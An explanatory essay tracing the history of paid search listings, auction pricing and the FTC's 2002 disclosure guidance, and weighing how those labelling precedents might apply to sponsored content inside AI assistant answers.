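# Paid search listings and their labels as a precedent for sponsored content in AI assistant answers

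## Paid results, unpaid results and generated answers

A paid search listing is an entry that appears on a search results page, or appears higher on it, because the listed site's owner paid the search company. In 1998 the American company GoTo.com began selling the places in its results to the highest bidder, and regulators in several countries later required search companies to tell users about such payments. The companies have mostly done so through labels, which are words such as "Ad" or "Sponsored" beside the item, and separation, which means putting paid items in a different area of the page from unpaid results.

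Advertising reached ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, in 2026. Those ads appear outside the assistant's answers, but advertisers could also pay to change the answers themselves, and the experience of search is harder to apply there. A search page lists separate items that can each carry a label, whereas an assistant produces one continuous answer in which the recommendation, the reasons for it and any omissions are connected. If payment has influenced the whole answer, it is hard to say which words to label. How many of the search remedies would still work is an open question, and depends partly on how the systems produce what the user sees.

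### From a request to a response

In the mid-1990s, someone looking for a good travel insurer might have opened a web directory, a catalogue of websites that human editors sorted by subject. Clicking "Travel" and then "Insurance" led to a page of links, each with a line of description. The editors had chosen the links beforehand, and everyone who opened the page saw the same list.

A search engine replaces the editors with software. A program called a crawler, or spider, follows links across the web and copies the pages it reaches. The engine stores the copies in an index, the pool of pages it can show. When the user types "good travel insurer", a ranking formula scores the pages for relevance, using signals such as matching words and links from other sites. The engine then displays the best-scoring pages as a list of titles, short extracts and links. A result that the engine chose and ranked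 without payment is an unpaid result. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, calls it a natural result. The user still has to open a few links, compare them and decide.

An AI assistant takes over much of that last part. It is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to give useful replies. Before the conversation starts, the operator (the company that runs the assistant) gives the model a system prompt, a set of written instructions, normally hidden from the user, about such things as tone and forbidden topics. When the user asks about current insurers, the assistant will often use retrieval, in which software runs a search, fetches some documents and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then produces the answer a word or part of a word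 at a time, and each step depends on the system prompt, the question, the fetched documents and the answer so far. The traveller gets perhaps two paragraphs that name three insurers, compare their medical cover and recommend one.

Users cannot see much of this process. On a search page, the traveller can scroll down to the insurer in ninth place. If an assistant's software fetches pages about nine insurers and the answer mentions three, the traveller cannot tell that it also fetched pages about the other six. Many assistants link to their sources, which helps readers check facts such as prices, but the links do not show why one insurer came first or why another is missing. Readers also cannot tell which phrases the system prompt influenced.

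### Four things an insurer could buy

A search engine would rank the website of Larkfield, an invented insurer, ninth for the traveller's query. Larkfield is willing to pay to appear higher.

Larkfield could buy paid placement. In a staff letter about search engines, the FTC (2002) defined this as any programme in which sites can pay for a higher ranking, "with the result that relevancy measures alone do not dictate their rank". If Larkfield pays to move from ninth place to first, the eight insurers it passes remain on the page. In the bid-for-position listings that GoTo.com sold, the amount a site offered to pay, usually per click, directly determined its rank. The traveller needs to know only that the listing holds its position because of payment, and a label can convey that.

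Paid inclusion concerns which sites are in the search index, rather than their order in the results. Suppose Larkfield's site is new and the crawler has not reached it, so Larkfield pays the search company to add it to the index. The FTC staff's definition covers sites that would otherwise have stayed out of the index and sites that would have entered it later. The ranking formula may then treat Larkfield's site like any other, so that the traveller simply has one more insurer to consider, or the payment may also raise its rank. If every site in the index has paid to be there, the whole list is an advertisement, even if the ranking formula is impartial. A label on a single result does not explain this very well, because the payment changed the index and the traveller sees only a few results from it.

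In an assistant, Larkfield could buy a separate ad unit beside or below the answer. The traveller would read the same two paragraphs as before and, under them, see a box with the word "Sponsored", Larkfield's name and a link. If the operator keeps the advertising from influencing the answer, this is search advertising on a new kind of page, and the ad can still be labelled and kept separate from the answer.

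The remaining possibility is in-answer sponsorship, where payment changes the wording, ranking, choice or omission of items inside the assistant's own answer. Larkfield might pay to be the first of the three insurers in the answer, to be described in warmer adjectives, to have the answer leave out that its policy excludes skiing accidents, or to keep a cheaper rival out altogether. If Larkfield paid to be first, the word "Sponsored" could follow its name and would be roughly accurate. If it paid to keep a rival out, there would be nothing on the screen to label, and every sentence in the answer could still be true.

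The older categories can also apply within the assistant. If Larkfield paid for a guaranteed place among the documents that the software fetches, that would be paid inclusion. It would become in-answer sponsorship once it changed what the traveller read.

### The American test for deception

The FTC has dealt with paid search results under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general law that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The statute does not define "deceptive", and the usual starting point is still the interpretation the FTC (1983) gave in a policy statement addressed to Congress. Under that interpretation, a business deceives if its statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their choice.

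Because the standard is "likely to mislead", the Commission does not have to find anyone whom the business actually fooled. An omission can also be deceptive, but only if the business left out something that consumers needed to know to avoid forming a false belief. The Commission also judges the overall impression of an advertisement or transaction, so a true sentence in small print may not correct a false headline.

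The test is how reasonable consumers would understand a practice, so an unreasonable misunderstanding by a few people does not make it deceptive. The 1983 statement borrows an example from a 1963 FTC decision, which observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker elsewhere does not deceive by using the name. A practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers, though the Commission put no percentage on the phrase. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. A search company therefore cannot defend a faint "Ad" marker by showing that most users noticed it, if a sizeable share of reasonable users did not. Where a business aims a practice at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the Commission asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand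 it.

The last element is materiality. Information is material if it is likely to affect what a consumer buys or does. The Commission accepts consumers' preferences as they are. If travellers would choose differently on learning that Larkfield had paid for first place, the payment is material, and nobody has to prove that Larkfield's policy is worse than the others.

For a new kind of product, it is hard to establish what consumers believed. The Commission sometimes presumes the belief and sometimes requires evidence of it. In one case described in the 1983 statement, the Commission dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska natives had made the goods by hand. For search engines, the FTC staff inferred the belief from history. The engines had always ranked results by relevance, so users could reasonably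 expect them to continue doing so. Assistants have a much shorter history from which to infer what users expect.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released for public comment in July, would apply the deception test to companies that market AI systems. Its main target is undisclosed ideological steering. But Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) explains that motive is irrelevant under the proposal, so a company that bent answers for commercial profit would face the same analysis. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objected that the Commission had asserted what consumers expect without evidence. The proposal relied on a finding that users accept AI output without checking it more than 90% of the time, and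 Sayyed replied that this may show reliance but is weak evidence of what people think the system is for. That objection seems right as far as it goes, but hidden payment is probably an easier case than hidden ideology because the Commission has half a century of decisions about people who mistook an advertisement for independent advice.

### Advertising in the form of an article or a programme

Those decisions rest on a rule older than the web, that people should be able to tell advertising from editorial content, the material a publisher or broadcaster presents as its own independent work. The FTC's 2015 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* traces the rule to a 1960s newspaper column that advertised local restaurants but read like a feature article. It named the chef, described how the kitchen prepared a dish and mentioned whether there was dancing. The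 Commission concluded in 1968 that the column needed a clear notice and suggested the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in readable type close to the text.

One of the cases the FTC staff relied on when they wrote to search companies in 2002 was a 1993 order against National Media Corporation over infomercials, which are advertisements as long as a television programme and often in the style of one. The Commission charged that viewers took a paid commercial for an independent show. Its first case of this kind, in 1989, concerned a sunglasses advertisement that opened by welcoming viewers to "Consumer Challenge", introduced a host, promised the help of investigative reporters and asked whether the product was an innovation or a rip-off. In nearly every infomercial case since then, the Commission's order has required the words "PAID ADVERTISEMENT" at the start of the programme and again whenever viewers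 hear how to order.

The other case, from 1996, involved a book on public speaking. Georgetown Publishing House mailed millions of people what looked like a review torn from a magazine, with a ragged edge, a byline and a page number. A yellow sticky note on it addressed the recipient by name and added "Try this. It works! J." According to the FTC's announcement of the settlement, the publisher had produced it all itself. Both this case and National Media's ended in consent orders, in which a company accepts restrictions without admitting a violation. The orders therefore reflect the Commission's position, not a court's ruling.

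The apparent source of the message misled people in these cases. The FTC holds that an advertisement in a misleading format is deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true, because people trust a recommendation more when they think it is independent. By that reasoning, Larkfield could not defend itself by showing that its travel insurance is good.

The same guidance shows that labels are not always enough. In 1967 the Commission warned that an advertisement may copy an article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" becomes meaningless and cannot cure the deception. In 2011 it alleged that fake news sites for weight-loss products were deceptive, even though some of the pages carried the word "Advertorial" in small print along the top border. A disclosure also has to appear together with the misleading impression, so a notice that people see only after clicking through to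 another page comes too late. Sponsorship inside an AI answer would imitate unpaid content more closely than any of these advertisers did, since the same model writes the paid and unpaid passages in the same style.

An assistant's operator might try to rely on the FTC's exception for product placement. The FTC does not generally expect a notice when a company pays for its product to appear in a film or television drama, because showing a soft drink on a table makes no factual claim that viewers could believe too readily. The exception seems unlikely to cover the travel insurer, because the traveller asked which insurers are good, and naming Larkfield in reply makes a claim about it.

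The Commission's 2014 case against the home security company ADT may be a closer parallel than any of the format cases. ADT paid spokespeople who appeared on television and radio as impartial expert reviewers and did not mention the payment. The payment applied to the speaker's advice as a whole, so the interviews could not be divided into paid and unpaid parts. The FTC's rule for endorsements addresses this by requiring disclosure of the connection between the endorser and the seller. That works fairly well for a guest who has one sponsor and one product to discuss. But an assistant answers questions on every subject, and might have a sponsor for travel insurance and none for headache remedies. A general notice that some answers are sponsored would leave a traveller unable to tell whether the answer about insurance was sponsored.

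## GoTo.com and ranking by bid

Open Text, a software company that ran one of the better-known search engines of the mid-1990s, tried selling places in its results before GoTo did. In 1996 it offered "preferred listings", in which payment guaranteed that an entry would stay in the top ten results for some time (Marchiori, *The Quest for Correct Information on the Web*, 1997). The listings caused an uproar, and the engine closed in March 1998.

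In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, two Stanford students who were then building Google, connected the outcry over Open Text's sale of listings with the fact that it was no longer a viable search engine. Danny Sullivan, who edited a newsletter on the search industry, gave a different explanation in *The Search Engine Report March 31, 1998*, writing that Open Text had decided to concentrate on its other software. Yahoo had replaced Open Text with AltaVista as its search partner in mid-1996, and Open Text's index had stopped growing while the web continued to grow. Sullivan's account of the closure does not mention paid listings. There was certainly a backlash, but there is little evidence that it caused the closure.

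GoTo opened in 1997 as an ordinary search engine and switched to paid listings in February 1998. It belonged to Idealab, a Californian company that started internet businesses, and the idea came from Idealab's founder, Bill Gross. By July more than 1,000 sites were paying, and Sullivan remarked in *The Search Engine Report July 1, 1998* that nobody was making a fuss. He offered some possible reasons. The web might have matured since 1996. Gross had suggested that a new service had no reputation for paid listings to damage. GoTo's chief executive, Jeffrey Brewer, thought people did not care how a search engine chose its results as long as they liked them.

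AltaVista's experience a year later counts against Brewer's explanation. In April 1999 the company that sold AltaVista's advertising wrote to its customers offering them the first listing on the page, with a mock-up in which nothing seemed to separate paid results from unpaid ones. Word got out, and people objected on mailing lists and web forums for over a week before AltaVista announced anything. The programme turned out to be mild. It put up to two paid links in a separate box and moved the unpaid results down the page without otherwise changing them. In *The Search Engine Update, May 4, 1999*, Sullivan attributed the anger to AltaVista's silence and to a belief that every major engine had an "editorial" area that money should not influence. GoTo had publicised its method prominently and had few earlier users to disappoint, so Gross's explanation seems the better one. It also fits the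 FTC staff's later reasoning about what users had come to expect. An assistant that has given unpaid advice for years is closer to AltaVista's position than to GoTo's.

### A price as a filter

Gross maintained that he had set out to improve search, and that the advertising money was secondary. Search engines of the time relied heavily on matching words, and site owners exploited this. In *Search Engines*, an article for Time magazine, Cohen wrote that a site could hide the word "motherhood" 1,000 times in its pages and rank first for that word on some engines. Hiding words cost nothing, but Gross reasoned that if a site had to pay for every visitor, the trick would stop being worthwhile, because visitors who wanted something else would leave without buying.

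He also claimed that the sites with the most to offer would generally pay the most. Brewer similarly said in ClickZ's *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory* that GoTo let the marketplace determine "the ranking and relevance of search results".

The argument that paying per click discourages spam is fairly strong. If one visitor in a hundred buys something and the sale brings in $20 of profit, each visitor is worth 20 cents, and a site that bids 50 cents loses 30 cents a click. A site that misleads people into visiting will usually sell to fewer of them, so it can't afford to bid as much.

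The larger claim is weaker, because a bid measures what the visitor is worth to the site. That may be a reasonable guide to what the site is worth to someone who wants to buy golf clubs, but it is a poor one for someone worried about an illness. In 2000, GoTo's top listing for "heart disease" was Drkoop.com, a medical information site that had bid $1.01, followed by a company that helped people pay less for health care, which had bid $1. The American Heart Association, which had not paid, was 46th, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther* (2000). When Cohen searched for "motherhood", GoTo's first result was a seller of nursing bras, and Google's was a non-profit site on safe motherhood. InternetNews, in *GoTo.com Should Search For More Revenues, Not IPO Cash* (1999), objected more generally that many people who search want information and don't want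 to buy anything.

Critics compared GoTo to a reference librarian who recommends books according to what the publishers pay her. Gross compared it to the Yellow Pages, the printed business directory, where everyone knows that a bigger advertisement costs more. His comparison is fair only if users know that advertisers pay for higher positions, so his defence of ranking by bid depended on disclosure from the start.

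### What Brin and Page expected

Brin and Page's paper is mostly a technical description of Google, with an appendix on advertising that does not mention GoTo. When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which ranked highly because of the links pointing to it. They wrote that a search engine that took money for phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

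Brin and Page worried more about small biases than about open sales of rank. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. It could also profit from poor results. They had noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. This single case is suggestive, but Brin and Page did not show that the engine had left the page out on purpose. The incentive they described is real, though, because people need fewer advertisements when the unpaid results are better. They concluded that there should be a competitive, transparent search engine based in a university.

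GoTo avoided hidden bias by openly ranking its listings by payment. Those listings may have been worse for the person with heart disease, but nobody had secretly adjusted a score. Sponsorship inside an assistant's answer would be much closer to the small adjustment Brin and Page described than to anything GoTo sold.

### From a keyword to a charge

Advertisers on GoTo chose keywords, the search terms they wanted to appear for, and set a bid per click for each one. GoTo required an advertiser's site to have some relevance to the term. When a user searched for a keyword, GoTo listed the bidders from highest bid to lowest, followed by sites that had not paid. An advertiser paid only when a user clicked its listing, and each click cost the full amount of its own current bid. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

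In 2000, a search for "golf clubs" on GoTo.com returned 240 results. GolfandTennisWorld.com was first and paid $1.48 a click, while Onlygolfgifts.com was 100th and paid 1 cent. The remaining 140 or so sites paid nothing and ranked below every paying site, however good they were.

Advertising on GoTo was cheap by the standards of the time. Websites had mostly sold ads per thousand showings, in individually negotiated contracts that started at a few thousand dollars a month. GoTo's average bid was 17 cents, and a typical advertiser paid about $600 a month for 3,500 visitors. More than 25,000 advertisers had joined by 2000, when Yahoo had about 3,550. GoTo's revenue rose from $822,000 in 1998 to $26.8 million in 1999, but it lost $29.3 million that year. It spent $34.5 million on marketing, sales and services, and much of that went to browser makers and partner websites, which supplied 90% of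 its users.

GoTo also printed each site's bid beside its listing. Entrepreneur's *Pay To Play* (1998) described this practice and warned readers that a high rank was no sign of a site's quality. Someone looking at the golf results could see that the top shop had paid, how much it had paid, and why it ranked above the shop below it. Few labels since then have given users as much information. The bids explained the ranking because they alone set the order among paying sites.

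Advertisers could not buy exclusivity either, as InternetNews reported in *GoTo.com Claims More than 1,000 Advertisers*. Larkfield, the invented insurer, could have outbid a cheaper rival on GoTo, but the rival would still have been listed with its own price beside it.

### Why the prices went round in circles

GoTo ran a first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids. Unlike a sealed-bid house sale, where this format works well enough, GoTo's auction never closed, and advertisers could see each other's bids. An advertiser paying $1.48 when the next-highest bid was $1.20 could cut its bid to $1.21 and keep its place.

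*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) gives an example with two places on a page. The upper place gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 100. Three advertisers compete for them, and they value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01, which the $2 advertiser will not beat. The $10 advertiser can then take the top place for $2.02. The $4 advertiser responds with $2.03, the $10 advertiser bids $2.04, and the bids keep rising a penny at a time.

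The bids stop climbing once the $10 advertiser reaches $3.00. To outbid it, the $4 advertiser would have to pay $3.01, which would leave it 99 cents on each of 200 clicks, or $198 an hour. In the lower place at $2.01, it keeps $1.99 on each of 100 clicks, or $199 an hour, so it drops back to $2.01. The $10 advertiser then has no reason to pay $3.00. It cuts its bid to $2.02, and the climb begins again.

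*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) examined bids on 1,000 leading keywords from June 2002 to June 2003 at GoTo, which had renamed itself Overture. For most keywords, most of the time, the top bids rose slowly and then fell suddenly. Many of the bidders were computer programs that raised a bid by a cent whenever a rival overtook it and lowered it when the price was no longer worth paying.

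The cycles undermined Gross's argument. When two advertisers competed in this way, the one that valued the top place more held it only about half the time, and the order of the listings depended partly on whose program had bid last. The cycles could also cost the search company money. If the $10 advertiser had a fast program and the others changed their bids by hand once a day, the company could collect at most $2.02 a click, even if the top place was worth far more.

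Overture's actual loss is harder to estimate. Edelman and Ostrovsky compared its income with what it might have earned from an auction that charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from the others. The alternative would have earned an average of about 7% more on keywords with at least ten bidders, but about a third less across all keywords. They treated both figures as lower bounds and the busy keywords as the better guide, since the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing.

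### Bid times relevance

Google had dealt with much of this problem in February 2002 by introducing an auction in which each advertiser pays just enough to beat the one below. If the three advertisers in the example bid what a click is worth to them, the $10 advertiser gets the upper place and pays $4, and the $4 advertiser gets the lower place and pays $2 (ignoring the extra cent). The $10 advertiser gains nothing by cutting its bid to $9 or $5, because its price depends on the bid below. Overture later adopted the same rule.

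Advertisers still had some reasons to game the auction. Suppose the upper place gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower place gets 199 instead of 100. If the $10 advertiser bids honestly, it keeps $6 on each of 200 clicks, or $1,200. If it bids $3 and takes the lower place for $2, it keeps $8 on each of 199 clicks, or $1,592. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten keywords about every seven minutes in the spring of 2005 and found that the top advertiser still changed often, with a median stay of 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo.

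Google's other change mattered more to users. It multiplied each bid by a score for the advertisement's quality, which was at first simply an estimate of how often people would click on it. The result is a relevance-weighted second-price auction, which uses two formulas:

Rank number = bid × relevance

Price per click = next advertiser's rank number ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose advertiser A bids $4 and has a relevance of 0.02, meaning that two of every hundred people who see its ad will probably click. Advertiser B bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.04. A's rank number is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 and B's is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so B wins despite bidding less. B pays 0.08 ÷ 0.04 = $2.00 a click, the smallest amount that keeps it level with A. A would have to bid more than $6 to outrank B.

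The search company earns more this way. For every hundred people who see B's advertisement, four click and B pays $2 per click, or $8 in total. If the company had ranked by bid alone, A would have won and paid B's bid of $3 for each of two clicks, or $6 in total.

Gross had hoped that willingness to pay would indicate relevance. Google estimated relevance separately and gave advertisers a discount for it, which is probably a better answer to his original problem. But a click shows only that an advertisement attracted someone, not that it helped them, and the auction compares advertisements only with one another, so the American Heart Association would still have needed to bid. Weighting bids by relevance also doesn't remove the incentive that worried Brin and Page, because people who find what they want in the unpaid results have less reason to click on an advertisement.

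The weighting also made GoTo's disclosure much less useful. If the page printed a price beside each advertisement, a user would see B above A at $2.00 and could not tell why without the relevance scores. Google later added other factors to the score, such as the quality of the advertiser's page, and Edelman and colleagues called the newer method less transparent. Advertisers could not see one another's bids on Google, though they could on Yahoo. OpenAI now uses a similar auction for the advertisements in ChatGPT, so users would learn little from printed prices there too.

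### The listings leave GoTo's own site

GoTo's bids were visible because GoTo ran the page they appeared on. That changed as the company struggled to attract visitors. InternetNews, in *GoTo Hedging Bets On B2B Campaign*, reported that its monthly audience had grown by only 7.4% in a year, against 24.2% for Yahoo and 50.1% for Excite. GoTo decided to supply listings to the portals instead of competing with them. Portals were sites such as AOL and Yahoo that combined search with news, email and shopping, and they had the audience GoTo lacked. GoTo collected the bids and split the money from each click with the portal, as The History of the Web's *GoTo* describes. By about 2001 its listings appeared on AOL, AltaVista, Lycos and MSN.

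An advertiser could now make one bid and appear on all these sites. Cohen wrote that GoTo's own site still showed what each advertiser had paid, but that users of some of the other engines could find it hard to tell who had paid at all.

The portals labeled paid listings differently. In 1999, before GoTo became its supplier, AltaVista put its own paid links in a box under the clumsy but explicit heading "AV Relevant Paid Links". Information Today reported in 2001 that MSN put paid listings under "Featured Sites". Readers could easily think that MSN's editors had picked them. Google, which sold its own advertisements, labeled them "sponsored links".

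Most of these companies kept paid listings in a separate area. In 2002, FTC staff looked at 12 search sites and found that 11 placed paid results above the unpaid ones or somewhere else prominent. Wording and design were more often the problem. For *Searching for Disclosure* (2004), Consumer Reports WebWatch examined the 15 most-visited search engines, including AOL and AltaVista, and judged that on eight of them the headings over paid listings were hard to spot, for instance because of small type or faint colours.

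Information Today thought critics were making too much of this. It pointed out that telephone directories are full of bold and oversized entries that businesses have obviously paid for, and that nobody feels deceived. The comparison was a good defence of GoTo's own page, where every paid entry carried a price, but a weaker one of a portal whose users had come for ordinary search results and found a few paid listings in the same style under a vague heading.

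The portals also had little reason to label paid listings more clearly, since they earned money when people clicked and a plain label might have put some people off. According to The History of the Web, Yahoo at one point got over a fifth of its revenue from Overture's listings, and in 2003 it bought Overture for more than a billion dollars. In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC about paid results that looked like ordinary ones. *Nader Group Criticizes Pay-for-Placement Search Engines*, an InternetNews article, lists AltaVista, AOL Time Warner, Microsoft and Terra Lycos among the companies named in the complaint, but not GoTo.

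## The FTC's 2002 letter on paid placement and paid inclusion

Commercial Alert, which consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Gary Ruskin founded in 1998, sent its complaint to the FTC on July 16, 2001. The complaint named seven companies and concerned eight of their search engines. According to AlterNet's *Search Engines Charged with False Advertising* (2001), Microsoft owned MSN, AOL Time Warner owned Netscape, Ask Jeeves owned Direct Hit, and Terra Lycos owned both Lycos and HotBot. The other three companies, AltaVista, LookSmart and iWon, ran engines under their own names.

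Ruskin complained that the companies put paid listings in search results without "clear and conspicuous disclosure that the ads are ads", and he asked the FTC to investigate whether this was deceptive. He did not object to paid listings themselves. He argued that search engines had begun with unpaid results, that people had grown used to these, and that nobody had told users about the change. He called this a high-tech "bait and switch". InternetNews also reported his argument that many users were new to the internet and might not recognise an advertisement there.

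The Independent's *Web search engines accused of posting 'adverts in disguise'* gave the example of a search for "used car" on AltaVista's British site. The first two results, Auto Trader and the online car retailer Jamjar, were advertisements listed under the heading "Featured Sites". The unpaid results came lower down.

The companies' replies were not very consistent. AltaVista said its users were already "very clear about the distinctions". Bill Bliss, the general manager of MSN Search, said in Information Today's *Consumer Watchdog Files Complaint Against Eight Search Engines for 'Crass Commercialism'* (2001) that Microsoft had always disclosed the nature of its "Featured Sites". In its notice, Microsoft explained that it accepted payment for some of them. Lasica's *Search engines and editorial integrity* (2001) reports two other defences. An MSN product manager said Microsoft's surveys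 showed that consumers already assumed all search results were for sale. Matt Stoever, a Lycos vice president, said the industry had trained users to avoid anything that looked commercial, so calling the listings paid "hurts the user".

Stoever's reply probably helped Commercial Alert's case more than Lycos's. If people skip a listing when they learn that someone paid for it, knowing about the payment affects their choice, which is roughly what the FTC means by material information.

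Information Today defended the companies on financial grounds. AltaVista's parent had just reported a quarterly loss of nearly $1 billion, and a few advertisements seemed acceptable if they kept search engines running. But that argument supports selling listings, a practice Ruskin accepted, and Information Today also conceded that clearer labels probably wouldn't reduce the engines' traffic.

### Guidance instead of a case

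The FTC replied on June 27, 2002. Heather Hippsley, the acting associate director for advertising practices, wrote that the staff had decided not to recommend formal action "at this time". She added that this was not a decision on whether the companies had broken the law.

The staff sent letters of guidance to the seven companies. They also sent them to Google, InfoSpace, Overture, Yahoo and Disney's internet group because those companies' services had large audiences. Beverly Thomas, one of the two FTC attorneys mainly responsible for the recommendations, told Sullivan that the letter was "not a threat letter but guidance and education", as he reported in ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 3*. However, Hippsley had written that clearer disclosure would help businesses "avoid possible future Commission action". Ruskin read that as a threat and was pleased.

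### Why past practice mattered

The FTC staff reasoned that users expected search engines to rank results by relevance, as engines always had. If a company inserted paid listings without saying so, users might believe the engine had independently judged the higher sites to be more relevant. The staff thought users would probably care whether a site had paid for its position, so a company that departed from that practice might need to disclose the payment clearly to avoid deceiving them.

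A search company could mislead users in this way without making a false statement, because users' false belief came from the company's earlier conduct and its silence about the change. Hippsley worded the conclusion cautiously, writing that consumers "may reasonably expect" impartial ranking and that a departure "may need to be disclosed".

In ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 1*, Sullivan dated the modern web search engine to 1994 and wrote that the engines sold few or no listings for the next six years, with GoTo the main exception. GoTo made its first big distribution deal, with Netscape and AOL, in September 2000, and within about a year every major engine displayed paid listings prominently. In the staff's view, only about six years of unpaid results could lead people to expect them. ChatGPT had given answers without advertising for more than three years before 2026, so a similar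 argument for assistants seems plausible.

But expectations based on past practice can change. If every search engine sells listings for long enough, users may come to assume that they do, as Microsoft claimed users already did. The argument is also weaker against a company that has sold placement openly from the start, so an assistant that launched with prominently disclosed sponsored answers would be harder to fault on this ground than one that added them later. The staff also relied on the older rule that people should be able to tell advertising from editorial content, which does not depend on the history of search.

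### What the surveys could prove

Hippsley acknowledged that there were very few studies of what users knew. The main one was a Consumer WebWatch poll of 1,500 American internet users, conducted between December 2001 and January 2002. Sixty per cent had not heard or read that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. Eighty per cent said it was important for search engines to disclose such fees, including 44% who said it was very important. The staff also cited a survey for the BBC in which 71% of British users were unaware that search engines took such fees.

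The pollsters also asked how people would react if a search engine told them clearly that some sites had paid for prominence, and the answers gave less support to the case for disclosure. It would make no difference to 56%, while 30% would be less likely to use the engine and 10% more likely. The FTC's test does not require a majority, even if a search company could argue from these answers that most people did not care. The question was also about choosing a search engine, and someone might stay with the same engine and still skip its paid listings.

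The 60% figure also measures general knowledge, and someone who had never heard of paid ranking might still understand the heading "Sponsored Links" the first time they saw it. The survey therefore supported the case for disclosure but could not show which labels worked.

Consumer WebWatch then commissioned *False Oracles* (Marable, 2003), a study in which four anthropologists watched 17 people search on 15 sites. A screening question had established that none of the participants knew about paid placement. Over 163 searches, 41% of the links they chose were paid. When the anthropologists explained paid placement, every participant was surprised, and all said that paid links were often too hard to recognise. Their surprise is weak evidence about the wider public, because the group was small and included nobody who already knew about the practice. The study also did not check whether the paid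 links were less relevant than the others.

### "Sponsored", "Featured" and "Spotlight"

All but one of the seven companies' 12 search sites already separated paid results from unpaid ones, so the staff's main concern was the wording of the labels. They thought a good label made clear that a site was higher on the page because it had paid. They considered "Sponsored Links" and "Sponsored Search Listings" a step in the right direction, but some sites that used those terms had a second group of paid listings under a vaguer heading, such as "Recommended Sites", "Premier Listings" or "Start Here". Other sites used "Products and Services", "News", "Resources" or "Spotlight", or had no label.

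The staff did not insist on separation. A company could insert paid results among unpaid ones if it marked them clearly. The letter listed four factors for judging a disclosure:

- prominence
- placement
- presentation, meaning words and a format that people can easily understand and that nothing else contradicts
- proximity to the claim that the disclosure explains

Thomas and her colleague Dean Forbes were reluctant to say which companies had got disclosure right. In ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 2*, Sullivan reported that they personally liked Google's coloured boxes marked "Sponsored Link" and Yahoo's "Sponsor Matches" heading, which had a link reading "What are Sponsor Matches?" AltaVista put its paid listings in their own area under "Products and Services", with a small "Info" link to a page that openly described the sites as advertisers. Sullivan thought AltaVista failed because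 users had little reason to click the link unless they already suspected that the listings were advertisements.

The FTC also published advice for the public, reprinted in Chief Marketer's *Being Frank About Search Engine Rank*. It told users that headings such as "featured listings", "search partner" and "products and services" could be a sign of paid placement. FTC staff had just criticised much the same phrases as ambiguous. The advice was sensible while companies still used such headings, but it left users to work out what they meant.

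### Paying to enter the index

Paid inclusion was harder to deal with. Some programmes indexed only sites that had paid, while others mixed paying and non-paying sites. A fee might also buy a faster review, more frequent crawling, or the indexing of pages deeper within a site. The results could be confusing. Lasica reported that LookSmart's "Featured Listings" were paid placements, but that a separate group called "Reviewed Web Sites" also included sites that had paid.

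Commercial Alert regarded paid inclusion as advertising inside the editorial results. The FTC staff did not go that far. Where payment did not affect ranking, they thought many programmes benefited consumers by adding sites and pages the engine might otherwise have missed. They suggested that a company could advertise that payment did not affect its rankings.

The staff wanted prominent disclosure if payment distorted the rankings. They also wanted disclosure if every site in an index had paid, because the search engine would then be "essentially an advertising medium".

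Hippsley's letter was less clear about programmes that mixed paying and non-paying sites without changing the ranking formula. She wrote that companies needed to disclose paid inclusion "in some instances", but the final recommendations called for disclosure without that limit. Forbes told Sullivan that companies should disclose any paid inclusion programme, including one that gave no ranking boost. Thomas explained that companies could do this by telling users that the programme existed, how it operated and how it might affect the results, without marking or separating each paying site.

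In the staff's view, none of the named engines that used paid inclusion explained it adequately. Users could not tell from headings such as "Results", "Matching Sites" and "Web Directory Sites" that some of the sites had paid, nor could they tell from a supplier's logo or the words "Powered By" at the bottom of the page.

MSN's "Web Directory Sites" section was hard to give a better heading because it often contained LookSmart listings, which mixed non-commercial sites, commercial sites that had paid and commercial sites that had not. Sullivan tried headings such as "Paid & Unpaid Results" and did not much like any of them. He thought a company could keep the old heading and add a sentence under it, but he favoured a small icon beside each paying site. Sinclair (2004), in *Regulation of Paid Listings in Internet Search Engines*, warned that labelling such sites as paid could lead people to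 dismiss a relevant result as an advertisement. He preferred a notice on the results page that payment had played a part, with a fuller explanation elsewhere.

That solution depends on an honest and accurate explanation. All the major engines with paid inclusion said it gave no ranking preference, but Computerworld's *Feds Suggest Search Sites Disclose Deals* reported that Lycos re-indexed paying sites every 48 hours and other sites only twice a month. Tom Wilde, who ran search at Lycos, acknowledged this might push paying sites higher. Suppose Larkfield, the invented insurer, and a rival both add cover for skiing accidents on the same day. If only Larkfield has paid, a search for "ski insurance" could find its new page almost two weeks before the rival's, even though the formula treats both sites the same.

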